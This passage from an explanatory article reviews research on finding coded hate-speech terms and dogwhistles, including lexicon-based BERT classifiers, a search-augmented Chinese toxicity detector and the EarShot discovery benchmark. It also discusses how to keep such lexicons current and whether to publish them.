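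A test in English seems to show a much larger benefit. In *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection*, Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on whole posts and another on listed antisemitic terms and the words around them. The combined system flagged a post if either classifier did. The test set had 95 antisemitic posts and 37 others.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 |
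|---|---|---|---|
| Whole posts | 90% | 83% | 0.86 |
| Listed terms and nearby words | 73% | 97% | 0.86 |
| Combined | 92% | 100% | 0.96 |

The combined result can't be right if the system worked as described. Based on its precision and recall, the classifier for listed terms wrongly flagged about 34 of the 37 other posts. The combined system would also flag those posts, limiting its precision to about 74% and its F1 to about 0.85. A program that flagged every post would have an F1 of 0.84. The experiment therefore gives little support for adding a lexicon, although a better test might still find a benefit.

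### Looking up unfamiliar words

A model that can search the web doesn't need every definition in advance. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Terms, New Toxicity* with a lexicon of 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning. Only some of the terms insult a group, and others refer to topics such as sex or crime.

They gathered candidates from slang websites, existing datasets and comments on the social network Weibo. For each candidate, they gave a language model the top nine Google results and asked whether the term had a toxic meaning. Reviewers then checked the entries in two rounds, with different people each time.

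Cui and colleagues built SeTox by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search for a suspicious term before classifying a sentence. The table gives the share of 490 toxic sentences that each system caught, and the share for terms unfamiliar to the original Qwen model.

| System | All toxic sentences | Terms unknown to Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 62.1% | 52.4% |
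| SeTox without search | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| SeTox with search | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without search | 91.8% | 91.5% |

Most of SeTox's improvement came from training. Search added about five percentage points overall and nine for unfamiliar terms. One unfamiliar term came from a television gala in February 2024, four months after the Qwen model's knowledge cutoff, and without search the model made up a meaning for it. The high score for Gemini, a newer and larger model, suggests that more recent training can also teach a model many such terms.

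The test favours search, because a term could enter the lexicon only if Google results revealed its toxic meaning. Search would be less useful for a code that nobody has explained. SeTox's accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged only two of the 134 harmless sentences, but the 134 seem to have contained harmless slang, not the abusive terms in their ordinary senses. For example, "Android" is an insult for people seen as low-class, and the result doesn't show whether SeTox would also flag a post about an Android phone.

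Telling a model how people form codes may help with terms that have no published explanation. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) gave three language models prompts containing a classification of the methods people use to disguise meanings. On 2,000 labelled posts from TikTok and Bluesky, this worked better than using any of four existing classifications or no classification. A description of how sound-alikes are formed should stay useful longer than a list of them. The posts included euphemisms and other disguised language as well as abuse, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds racist codes.

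### From known terms to new ones

Discovery programs use known codes, called seed terms, to look for others. They usually assume that people use new codes in the same sorts of posts as old ones. Kikkisetti and colleagues, most of them at American University in Washington, developed a method for antisemitic terms:

1. They collected 659 posts from lightly moderated platforms, using 16 seed terms. Trained analysts labelled 475 of the posts as antisemitic.
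2. A program listed the two-word and three-word phrases in the posts and picked out 200 that were both distinctive and frequent.
3. It removed the seed terms, duplicates and phrases that openly mentioned Jews, which left 94 candidates.
4. A version of BERT, trained further on 56,000 similar posts, compared the words around each candidate with the words around the seed terms. The program selected the candidates with the most similar surroundings.
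5. The researchers checked the candidates against three glossaries and investigated the remaining ones on the web.

To find distinctive phrases, the program used a standard measure called TF-IDF. In its simplest form, the score of a phrase in a post is:

score = times the phrase appears in the post × ln(number of posts / number of posts containing the phrase)

A phrase that appears twice in one post and occurs in 5 of the 659 posts scores 2 × ln(659/5), or about 9.8. If it occurs in 300 of them, it scores about 1.6. This weighting stops common phrases from dominating the list.

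The best version of the method selected 38 of the 94 candidates, and the researchers judged 24 of those to be antisemitic. It missed five other antisemitic terms, so its precision was 63%, its recall 83% and its F1 0.72. Its correct selections included "FEMA camps", which refers to a conspiracy theory that the US emergency management agency plans to imprison citizens. Its mistakes included "New York City" and "big part".

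A list of 38 terms that includes 24 useful ones is worth a human reviewer's time. But the researchers measured recall only against the 94 candidates, not against every code in the posts. They also chose some of the program's settings by looking at the results. They left out single words because they couldn't filter them well enough, so the method could not have discovered "skypes" or "googles".

### A harder test

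Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, created a test of discovery in much larger collections. A program gets about a fifth of the known dogwhistles in a collection as seeds and has to find the rest. The researchers used three collections:

- 16,000 Reddit posts from *Silent Signals*, all containing a dogwhistle.
- About 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right.
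- Seven million tweets, one million of which contained a term from the glossary.

They also built EarShot, a system for finding new coded terms. It turns every post into a vector and, for each post that contains a seed term, finds the post with the closest vector. One version then has a language model list the dogwhistles in the matching posts. Another keeps only the matching posts that a hate speech classifier or a language model flags, and extracts their most important words.

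Sasse and colleagues measured success with F0.5, a variant of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision because people have to review the suggestions:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The table compares EarShot with Word2Vec, the best of the older methods. Word2Vec searches for words that tend to have the same neighboring words as the seeds. All figures are percentages.

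| Collection | Word2Vec F0.5 | EarShot F0.5 | EarShot precision | EarShot recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 56.3 |
| Gab | 1.9 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

The paper describes the gains as 2 to 20 points, and the best scores in the table differ by 2.1 to 17.4 points. The relative improvement is large, but scores remain very low outside the Reddit collection, where every post contained a dogwhistle. On Twitter, EarShot found about two of the roughly 140 target terms, and nine out of ten of its suggestions were wrong.

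Another version of EarShot found 60.3% of the terms on Twitter, but its precision was only 0.9%, so a reviewer would have to read more than 100 suggestions for each correct one. That might be worthwhile for a team compiling a lexicon once a year, but probably not for moderators who need a new list every week.

These scores are much lower than the 0.72 at American University, but the tasks were very different. Kikkisetti and colleagues started with posts containing antisemitic terms and judged a short list of phrases, almost a third of which were antisemitic. EarShot searched millions of tweets, and every known term it missed lowered its recall.

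The scoring may also be too harsh, because a new code counts as an error if it isn't in the glossary. For example, EarShot found Gab users writing "Wakanda", the name of a fictional African country, in attacks on Black people. On the other hand, the language models may have seen the published glossary during training, which would make its terms easier to find.

None of the systems found dogwhistles written as emojis. They also did poorly on names and phrases that have many ordinary uses, such as "Federal Reserve", and usually found older terms more easily than recent ones. On Gab, the version of EarShot with a hate speech classifier mostly found open slurs, probably because the classifier had removed many of the coded posts before the program searched for new terms.

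### Keeping a lexicon current

In *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (The Conversation, 2026), three of the American University researchers describe how a few influential users introduce a coded term, which their community then adopts or drops. "Cultural Marxism" spread to a wider public, while a phrase that blamed Jews for Covid-19 vaccines soon disappeared. The project began with 46 terms from the American Jewish Committee's glossary, and trained researchers found another 24.

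A list can go out of date quickly. Suppose a lexicon covers 80% of coded posts and loses 5% of its remaining coverage each month as people switch to unlisted terms. After a year, it would cover 0.8 × 0.95¹², or 43%. None of these studies measured the real rate, which probably varies a great deal between political phrases and words chosen to get past a filter.

Updating a lexicon can be partly automated. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) presents a method for adding terms to existing lexicons and reports that the updated lists detected hate better. Someone still has to decide whether a suggested term belongs. Bai and colleagues kept a shared online document where any team member could add terms, and experts then reviewed them. The document also helped annotators label posts consistently, and they could all learn of a newly discovered code at once.

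Old entries need review too. The Reddit users who called liberals "terrorists" were using a listed word with a new target, so a program that checked only for new words would have missed the change. The two Chinese lexicons define their terms, but neither format has a field for when people used a term in that sense. A date would help moderators spot definitions that need checking.

International lists can be a poor substitute for regional ones. *SWSR* (2021), a project on sexism in Chinese, found only 39 Chinese terms in Hatebase, a large multilingual lexicon. HurtLex, which covers more than 50 languages, had 4,251 Chinese terms. A longer list doesn't necessarily cover ethnic codes better, and each extra term that also has a common harmless meaning can add false alarms.

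Regional lists can also record where a word is abusive. The Nigerian word "aboki", for example, can be an insult in the south but is an ordinary word in the north. Some regional lists are official, like the Kenyan one that includes "madoadoa". The risk with a government list is that officials may be tempted to include words their critics use.

### Publishing the list

A public lexicon helps small sites, annotators and researchers, but abusers can also use it to see which terms moderators know. Abusers may then switch to new terms, or learn old ones they hadn't heard of. Kruk and colleagues nevertheless released their examples, along with the millions of unsorted passages, so that others could expand the dataset. De Kock and colleagues share their data and models on extremist vocabulary only with verified researchers who ask for them.

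Restricting access can also make detection harder, because language models can learn codes from public explanations, and SeTox's searches work only if someone has published a term's meaning. A compromise would be to publish well-known terms, whose users gain little from secrecy, and share recent ones privately with moderators until journalists or others expose them.

Discovery programs can also harm people who use coded language to protect themselves, such as members of a persecuted minority who use a private word to arrange a meeting. Sasse and colleagues warn that their system could expose the language of activists or marginalised groups, and might disproportionately label minority communities' speech as dogwhistles. They recommend that people review a system's output before anyone acts on it. The reviewers would need to know the community well enough to recognise such private words and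 keep them off the list.
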